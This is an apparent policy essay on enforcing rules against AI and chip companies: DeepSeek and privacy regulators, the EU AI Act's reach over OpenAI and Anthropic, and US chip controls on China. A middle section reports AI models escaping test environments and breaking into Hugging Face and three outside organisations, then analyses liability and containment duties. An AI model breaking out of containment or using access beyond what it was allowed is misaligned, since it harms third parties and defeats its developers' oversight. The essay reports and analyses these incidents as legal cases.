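For privacy regulators this can be a good outcome. A model running on a German server doesn't have to send anything to DeepSeek, so the transfer to China that Berlin objected to does not happen. The company operating the server could still misuse people's prompts, but German authorities can inspect and fine it. The head of the South Korean commission similarly said, while DeepSeek's downloads were suspended, that the use of open-source models should be encouraged as long as the authorities watched for security problems (Asia Business Daily, *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply*).

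Local hosting does not help people whose personal data went into the model during training. The Berlin commissioner's annual report notes that deleting such data may be impossible without deleting the whole model or retraining it to forget. Once a developer has published the weights, every copy must be deleted or retrained. The report therefore argues that companies must respect people's objections before training begins, because later objections may be useless.

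A block also does little if the state objects to what a model can produce, because someone who runs an image model at home can make a fake nude without going through an app store. The EU's ban covers that person's conduct too, but the authorities have to find out about it before they can enforce the ban.

A US government order dated 24 July 2026 requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, with exceptions on request. According to TecnoAndroid's *DeepSeek vietata nelle agenzie civili USA*, the order also covers software that other firms have built with DeepSeek's technology, even if it doesn't mention DeepSeek by name. Blocking DeepSeek's app would not affect such software. The government can impose this rule because it controls its own purchasing, but the order does not apply to private firms or citizens.

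The order may also be broader than its privacy rationale requires. The Department of Homeland Security argued that Chinese authorities could obtain Americans' data because DeepSeek keeps its servers in China. This concern does not apply to a copy of the model running entirely on American servers, so excluding such a copy would need a different justification, such as distrust of the model itself.

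### Why DeepSeek accepted some terms and refused others

DeepSeek had little direct income to lose in any of these countries. The AGCM notes that DeepSeek offers its services free and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. The loss from exclusion, L in the inequality (1 − s)L > c, was therefore probably small, consisting mainly of users and reputation. When L is small, a company will accept only terms that are easy to meet.

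The terms DeepSeek accepted were easy to meet. The AGCM mainly wanted warnings and a translation. South Korea wanted a Korean privacy policy, an opt-out, a lawful basis for transfers and the deletion of some prompts, but it let DeepSeek keep sending data to China. Berlin demanded that the company stop sending data there or provide protection equivalent to the EU's. DeepSeek cannot change the Chinese authorities' powers over data in China, so it would probably have had to build a separate service outside China for Europeans or leave the German market.

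A regulator does not secure compliance just by stating its terms. Berlin's regulator gave DeepSeek three ways to comply, and DeepSeek refused them all. The Garante's order gave none. Clearer terms might not have secured compliance in Italy either, because the Garante also objected to storage in China, but they might have led to smaller improvements, such as an Italian privacy policy or a European representative.

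Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek learned how to deal with foreign regulators. It answered the Garante within a day, when its app had only just become famous, and may not have had good legal advice. By April it had reached an understanding with South Korea. But it later refused Berlin's terms, so inexperience cannot be the whole reason. It may also value the South Korean market more than the German one, which would make L larger in South Korea. There are too few cases to separate this from the difference in cost.

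South Korea's approach probably did more for DeepSeek's users than either European privacy case. Users there can now read the policy in their own language, keep their prompts out of training and refuse transfers abroad. Berlin demanded much stronger protection, but at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had not met its terms and Germans could still download the app. The South Korean result falls short of European law, so a European regulator could not simply copy it. The GDPR does not let an authority approve routine transfers to China merely because the company discloses them and offers an opt-out.

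## The EU AI Act and American developers backed by their government

DeepSeek earned little or nothing in the European countries that acted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have paying customers across the EU, so they have much more to lose there. The threat of fines and exclusion therefore gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, leverage over them that Italy's Garante lacked over DeepSeek. But the US government objects to European penalties on American technology firms and has threatened to retaliate.

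### How the Act reaches developers abroad

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Article 2(1)(a), quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), applies the Act to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, whether the provider is located in the EU or elsewhere. The Act applies regardless of where the company trained the model or keeps its servers.

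The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the obligations of model providers. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

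A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative established in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. A developer with European customers has a stronger reason to comply than Clearview had to follow the similar rule in the GDPR, because the Commission can interfere with the developer's sales.

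These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq, it can demand information under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission says it can also require a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, although a recall cannot retrieve copies of published weights.

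The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A provider that ignores a request for information, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined up to the same amount.

Because the limit on fines depends on worldwide turnover, a developer with 2% of its sales in the EU could face a fine larger than a year's European revenue. It might prefer to leave the EU. The Commission would then have the same trouble collecting the money as the regulators that fined Clearview, so the threat of a fine works best against companies that want to stay.

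### Models that are never sold in the EU

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the Claude incidents to a configuration error by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which gave the models a real internet connection instead of a simulated one.

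According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that OpenAI used only internally (Andrš 2026). It is not obvious that a company has placed a model on the EU market if it never offers the model to anyone there, but Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still apply.

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out several ways to reach that conclusion. The Act covers AI systems as well as models, and it applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer whose staff in Dublin or Paris use an unreleased system could fall under this wording. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and systems whose output someone uses in the EU. These arguments all depend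 on a connection to the EU, so they are weaker for a model that only researchers in San Francisco use.

Another argument applies to models that a company sells or will later sell. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the duties for a general-purpose model last for its whole lifecycle, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the OpenAI models that broke out was Sol, then the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the Commission's safest legal option seems to be to examine how the company had managed Sol's risks, because it could do so without first proving that the Act covers models kept in-house.

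The main objection is that the Act exempts testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests that went wrong, and any liability falls under other laws, such as those against computer intrusion.

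The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. The developers had intended to test their models in isolation, which favours applying the exemption, but the models attacked real companies. The Act's drafters probably had planned field trials in mind, so it is uncertain whether an accidental one counts as testing in real-world conditions.

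Pistillo tries to reconcile the provisions by reading the Act as exempting work done before a company starts using a model internally, and as covering internal use after that, unless the model serves only scientific research. This reading would still leave a dispute over the OpenAI case, because an evaluation is a test, but a company may evaluate a model that its staff already use for other work.

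According to Punto Informatico, however, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. International law gives this position some support, because a state may regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. The text of the Act gives it less support, because Article 2(1)(a) refers to placing a model on the market, not to affecting the market, and the testing exemption contains no exception for models that escape.

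Another problem with the official's reading is that if the Act starts to apply only when a model gets out, the developer had no duty under it to prevent the escape. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a better argument from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But this assumes that the duty to assess risks already applied inside the laboratory, which is the point in dispute. The Commission has also asked the companies whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, so it apparently did not yet know how much harm they had done in Europe.

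California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo contrasts with the EU Act, is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, so the state can enforce that duty against their offices and staff there.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office, and 29 August was a Saturday.

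Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about security and about twenty others about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said Chinese firms had also received requests. Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives that figure for both subjects combined, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better.

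The security questions covered security itself, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as evaluation by outsiders and how companies monitor the use of their models. In October the inquiry turned to the summer's intrusions. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. According to KultureGeek, it had sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November.

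Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not announced any proceedings, findings of infringement or fines.

Four months is a short time for such a case. The Commission took two years to reach its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). If an AI case took that long, the developer may have replaced the model several times before the Commission decides. An order to improve testing procedures would stay useful for longer than an order about one model.

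The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Stan puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. A Commission official told Soares (2026), for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that 38 of the office's 145 staff are on the AI safety team. Another 34 work on regulation and compliance, and the Commission has proposed 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

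Staff numbers matter less if the office concentrates on a few developers, as Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI recommends. Thirty-six people could plausibly examine ten companies' risk assessments. Testing those companies' newest models independently would be much harder, because each test needs specialists, computing power and enough time before the next release.

### The code of practice as engagement

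For the first year, the Commission relied on a voluntary code of practice and on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss a company's risk assessments with its staff. It still describes these dialogues as its first choice and says it will use its powers, which include penalties, where they are not enough.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies with the Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's company, which she identifies as X, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused to sign.

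Although Meta refused to sign, it has the same legal duties under the Act and must persuade the AI Office that its own way of meeting them is adequate. The AI Office planned to work particularly closely with signatories during the first year, according to EUbusiness. Such contact may also spare a company formal questions. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the August requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some.

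The code may also help with the disputed cases. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout the model lifecycle, including development before a model reaches the market, and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, so they would find it awkward to argue that they could not be expected to manage risks during testing. However, the code is voluntary, and a court would probably treat a breach as evidence about compliance with the Act, not as an offence in itself.

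Engagement has given the Commission information it could not previously demand. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the enforcement powers took effect. But signing the code did not prevent the July intrusions, and the documents the two companies volunteered afterwards did not satisfy the AI Office. The dialogues may have improved the companies' practices in less visible ways, but neither side has published enough about them for an outsider to tell.

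### Threats of retaliation from the United States

The US government can protect American developers by threatening foreign regulators, without paying the developers anything. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies in July 2026, after the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. He warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could bring more such threats.

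In the inequality (1 − s)L > c, a patron helps a company by making good a share s of its loss. A threat against the regulator works differently, because it makes the loss less likely to occur at all. Let q be the company's estimate of the probability that the regulator will carry out its threat. The company then has a reason to comply only if

q(1 − s)L > c.

Suppose that exclusion or a fine would cost a developer L = 100, compliance costs c = 30, and nobody compensates the developer for the loss (s = 0). The developer complies if it thinks the probability of the loss, q, is above 0.3. If the prospect of American tariffs persuades it that q is only 0.2, its expected loss is 20, which is less than the cost of compliance, so it does better to refuse even though the penalty has not changed. If its government also replaced half the loss (s = 0.5), it would comply only if q were above 0.6.

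The Commission can raise q by imposing penalties despite the threats, and it has done so. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, because X's blue checkmarks deceived users and its advertising archive did not work properly. X had three months to comply. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) cites media reports that the company met the first deadline for proposing remedies and dealing with the fine. That suggests an American company backed by its government will still make concessions to keep its European business.

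The Commission said little publicly about its fine against X. It announced the fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and did not publish the decision. The US House of Representatives did so in January 2026, as part of its campaign against European digital regulation. When the organisation EU DisinfoLab asked the Commission why it had not released the text, the Commission replied in part that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. It has also declined to say whether X paid the fine or only provided a financial guarantee.

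Alaphilippe, who works at EU DisinfoLab, sees this as timidity and argues that platforms have no reason to fear a regulator that is afraid to enforce its own law. The Commission's approach has some merit, because a company may give way more easily if nobody announces its defeat, and a modest announcement gives Washington less to react to. But the House publicised the decision anyway, so the silence did not keep the dispute out of American politics. It also left other companies unsure whether X had paid, which lowers their estimate of q.

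Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst, is more pessimistic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile. He argues that the EU could once regulate foreign technology firms because few politicians elsewhere paid attention, which is no longer the case with AI. He says the US government treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity.

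The Hugging Face incident may be a better case for the Commission than Leicht's argument implies. The victim was an American platform, and Soares reports that US lawmakers responded to such threats by proposing that developers build shutdown mechanisms into their models. An inquiry into how OpenAI contains its models is harder to present as an attack on American business than a fine on Google for its conduct towards competitors. The Trump administration may still object, since it has generally opposed European penalties on American firms.

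### Whether EU rules spread to other markets

Supporters of the Act hope that it will also protect people outside Europe. The EU market is too large for most companies to abandon, and a company that must follow EU rules there may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The GDPR is the usual example. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent, and then had little reason to run a weaker system for other customers.

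Schwab and colleagues report an objection by Christoph, who argues that companies can divide AI compliance by market. A provider can offer the same trained model everywhere, but give European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and customers elsewhere only the minimum that local law requires. This costs little because the company has already paid for the expensive part, building the model.

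Companies already vary their services by jurisdiction. DeepSeek has specific terms for Italy, and Clearview's opt-outs differ by US state. A developer could turn on stronger filters only for European users.

Christoph makes a partial exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model itself. Iradukunda, whose view Schwab and colleagues also report, goes further. He argues that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model, not the products built on it, so adapting a model for each market would cost signatories more than applying the code worldwide. If he is right, the code would be a global minimum for the companies that signed its safety chapter, which do not include Meta.

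Both arguments seem right, but about different duties. Documentation and warnings are easy to confine to Europe, but anyone in the world can read a published summary of training data. It is expensive to train a separate version of a model that doesn't refuse to help with biological weapons, and few customers outside Europe would pay for it. Containment during tests is the hardest duty to limit to one region, since a developer usually tests a model before selling it anywhere, and an escaped model can attack a company in any country. If the Commission made OpenAI improve its test environments, people outside the EU would benefit as much as Europeans. But the Commission's authority is most doubtful here because of the research exemption.

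A developer can also comply selectively by withholding a model from the EU. Europeans would then lose access to the model but still be exposed to attacks by people who use it elsewhere. Whether a developer would do this depends on how much it earns in Europe and how much the safeguards cost. A threat to withhold a single new model is more credible than a threat to leave the EU market entirely.

EU rules can also spread when other governments copy them, but there is little evidence yet that governments are doing so in binding law. Schwab and colleagues examined rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading developer of their own. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the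 EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models, so a developer that kept a model out of the EU to avoid that duty would not face it in the other nineteen.

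## US chip controls on China

The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China because it wants to stop a rival state from developing the most capable AI and using it for military purposes. The European Union, by contrast, wants American developers to follow its AI rules and keep selling in Europe.

A Chinese developer cannot gain access to Nvidia's best chips by testing its models for dangerous capabilities or publishing risk assessments. The inequality (1 − s)L > c fits this case badly because the US is not asking the developer to comply with anything, so there is no cost of compliance, c. The controls are therefore weak evidence on whether withholding chips would make a developer obey a safety rule. They are better evidence on how much capability a state can deny by withholding chips and how fast the target replaces them (s in the inequality).

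### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The United States claims authority over such chips through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to items made abroad directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment comes from such technology. The rule applies to AI chips that exceed set performance limits and are going to China or other listed destinations. Nearly all makers of advanced chips rely on American design software and machines, so the rule covers chips from foreign-owned factories.

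The US government cannot inspect a Taiwanese factory without Taiwan's consent, but it can deny the factory's owner machines, spare parts and software. Losing these supplies would hurt TSMC far more than turning away a Chinese customer. In 2020 TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, after the United States extended the rule to cover them. Huawei's Ascend AI chips now depend largely on SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, and the United States restricts the machines that SMIC can buy.

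The controls are harder to enforce once a chip leaves the manufacturer. Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import* cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips into China in three months of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia CEO acknowledges smuggling of systems containing its chips*. Chinese firms have also rented chips in third countries, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to stop in November 2026.

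### The first rules and the H20

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China with slower connections. A year later the department dropped the connection-speed limit and adopted total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some weaker chips with high performance for their area.

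Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 990 × 16, or 15,800, more than three times the limit. To keep selling in China, Nvidia designed the H20, a much weaker chip that fell below the limits. The H20 still had fast memory, which made it useful for inference, or running a model after training.

The United States banned H20 exports as well early in President Trump's second term, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). It then reversed the ban, and Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 chips. But Beijing told companies to stop buying them, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia halted production and left thousands of finished chip dies unused at Amkor, an American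 packaging company. Chinese authorities also told large technology firms to cancel existing orders, and in October 2025 sent customs officers to major ports to check chip shipments.

### The terms for selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026)). According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to believe that broad bans were speeding up China's development of its own chips. They hoped that selling the H200 would slow that development, while the United States kept its lead by withholding the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

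The Commerce Department put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse a licence. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

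To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Volume | Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States |
| American supply | Exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users |
| Buyer | The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access |
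| Remote users | The exporter must list remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran |
| Use | The sale must comply with existing bans on military uses and users |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment in the United States |

A separate proclamation imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips that enter the United States but are not meant for use there (White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026)). The tariff applies to chips bound for China because the testing condition requires an H200 made in Taiwan to enter the United States first, and the importer pays the tariff before sending it on. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes these chips as imports.

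The rule applies only to exports from the United States. The presumption of denial still covers shipments to China from other countries, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). It also covers shipments to Chinese companies' operations outside China, so under the rules as written, ByteDance had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

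This is a form of conditional access. The conditions protect American supply and keep the chips from unapproved users, but they don't require the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities or add safeguards. The Commerce Department could have asked for such commitments when it asked for customer screening, although it would have had trouble checking them inside China.

### China's limits on the H200 and Nvidia's halt

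The United States approved ten Chinese companies as H200 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing let in few of the chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 by the time the January rule came out (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited by CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each in the preceding months. CNA also cites a July report by The Information that approvals might total fewer than 200,000. Chinese officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training models and to prefer domestic processors for inference.

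Beijing was thus letting in American chips for the work Chinese chips do least well and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. If it can sustain this policy, it gets some of the benefit of the H200 while keeping Nvidia's share of the Chinese market small.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and other licensed Hopper-generation chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, out of total revenue of $115.8 billion (Financial Express, 2026), so the halt put only about 2% of its sales at risk.

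Nvidia gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. The company was under pressure at the time over allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang had just resigned after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. At Trump's urging, Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after announcing his resignation. He has continued to argue for sales to China.

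### Which government kept the chips out

Since 2025, both the US and Chinese governments have restricted the trade in American chips, though commentators often treat a shortage of these chips in China as an effect of US controls. Which government's restrictions mattered more depends on the chip.

| Chip | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Banned it in 2025, then allowed it | Told companies to stop buying it |
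| H200 | Banned it until December 2025, then licensed some sales | Admitted limited quantities |
| Blackwell | Banned it | Has had no legal sales to approve |

Leaving smuggling aside, the number of chips that enter China cannot be higher than the smallest of three quantities: the number the United States allows and Nvidia is willing to ship (U), the number Beijing admits (B), and the number Chinese companies want to buy (D). In other words,

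imports ≤ min(U, B, D).

At least 600,000 H200 chips were available to China from the American side in 2026, because that many were already in Hong Kong. Beijing may have been willing to admit fewer than 200,000. A looser American rule would have made no difference, and a stricter one would have mattered only if it had cut the supply below the number Beijing would admit. Nvidia cut the supply to zero in November. The immediate loss to China was small because China had largely refused to accept the chips anyway, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observed (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). The cut may still have hurt companies that had hoped for another 10,000 chips to train a model.

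Blackwell chips are different because the United States bans all sales of them to China. Nobody knows how many the Chinese government would let in without that ban.

### The Trump–Xi meeting of November 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days after Nvidia announced its halt. They published no agreement on chips. China's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, and Trump did not raise them in his opening remarks, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That week, Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

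Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They had already unveiled this framework in May, and China gave no details or timetable for the plan (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). Xi also called for the two countries to communicate about AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Neither side announced that it would trade chips for safety commitments.

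The wish for a good meeting affected American policy. US media reported that Trump postponed tougher chip limits beforehand, and he told reporters that he did not want to insult China just before arriving. At the September summit in Washington, the US trade representative said his side had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks. The United States can't easily use the controls as leverage while saying they are not negotiable, but delaying a new restriction is a kind of concession.

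### The argument for withholding chips

Supporters of strict controls worry first about military use. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing where Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the "door must be slammed shut" on the route by which advanced chips reach China (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If a government cannot see how a chip is used inside China, it has little way to confirm that a civilian buyer keeps it from the military.

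They also argue that the leading models take so much computing power that a country with fewer and weaker chips will fall behind. It will have less computing power to train models, run them for customers and use them in further research. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule against renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Lau has an interest in complaining, but his remark suggests that access to American hardware still matters to the largest Chinese companies.

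Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that selling chips to China would not keep it dependent on them. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote in January 2026, as quoted in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026). He argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, but that this will take many years, and that chips sold in the meantime help Chinese developers when they would otherwise be weakest.

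### The argument for selling them

Huang replies that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. He has estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. If Nvidia cannot compete there, Huawei gains customers and revenue that would have gone to Nvidia. It can spend that revenue on better chips and then compete with Nvidia in other countries.

Software adds to the effect. Developers write programs for the chips they have, and switching to another make can take a lot of work. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips improve its software and train new engineers to use it. A ban on those chips makes them do the same for Huawei's software. When a Chinese developer then publishes an open model that runs well on Huawei's chips, companies in other countries have a reason to buy them.

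The United States may also lose influence by refusing to sell, because it can threaten to withdraw a product only from people who use it. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's because, in his view, the company wants to "hook" China and then have power over it. Under this argument, a state should sell enough to make the buyer dependent but withhold its best products, which was roughly the policy behind the H200 licences.

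Both men have commercial interests in the dispute. Nvidia earns money from chip sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. Their arguments depend on something neither company controls: whether China's government would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips.

### Chinese chips and models in 2026

The market figures seem at first to support Huang's view. The research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, would take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times. The share held by Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21%.

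But the United States loosened its rules on the H200 that year, while Beijing kept most of the chips out. The fall in foreign share in 2026 is therefore more likely to reflect Chinese import policy than American denial, though the ban on Blackwell must have contributed. A Chinese share of nearly 80% also doesn't mean that Chinese chips have replaced that much of the lost supply. If Chinese companies would buy 200 units of computing power in an open market but can get only 100, of which 80 are Chinese, domestic suppliers have met 40% of their demand.

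Prices suggest that much demand remains unmet. CNA reports that at the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Companies probably wouldn't pay this much if Huawei could supply enough comparable chips.

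Chinese chips handle some tasks better than others. According to CNA, Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200's capabilities, particularly for training. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper, say that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks. The article also notes that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei's hardware, supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend configurations. This is some evidence for Huang's warning about software, but it concerns only running the model, which DeepSeek could have trained on other hardware.

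Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers still train on American chips. The Indian Express reports that a study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese open models, which suggest that they were trained on Blackwell chips. US officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of using Blackwells. The patterns are indirect evidence and would presumably look the same whether a developer used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad. If the study is right, it counts against the view that Chinese chips are good enough for frontier training. It would also mean that some good Chinese models resulted from leaks in the controls, so they don't show how well China would do if the controls held.

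Huawei's future output depends heavily on SMIC. Global Times reports that SMIC's monthly capacity was about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That figure covers all of SMIC's production, including simple chips for cars and appliances, so it is a poor guide to how many AI processors SMIC can make. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. He added that companies can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this raises their operating costs.

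The gap between Chinese and American models is harder to interpret than the hardware figures. Researchers often express it as a lag, the number of months before a Chinese model matches a score an American model has already reached. The lag can stay the same while the difference in ability grows. If American models gain one point a month on a test and Chinese models are eight months behind, the difference is eight points. If both start gaining two points a month and the lag stays the same, the difference grows to sixteen points.

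A short lag would not prove that the controls had failed, either. Chinese developers can narrow the lag through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) or by using chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. To judge the controls, one would have to compare the actual lag with what it would be if Chinese developers had been free to buy any chip since 2022, and no benchmark can measure that.

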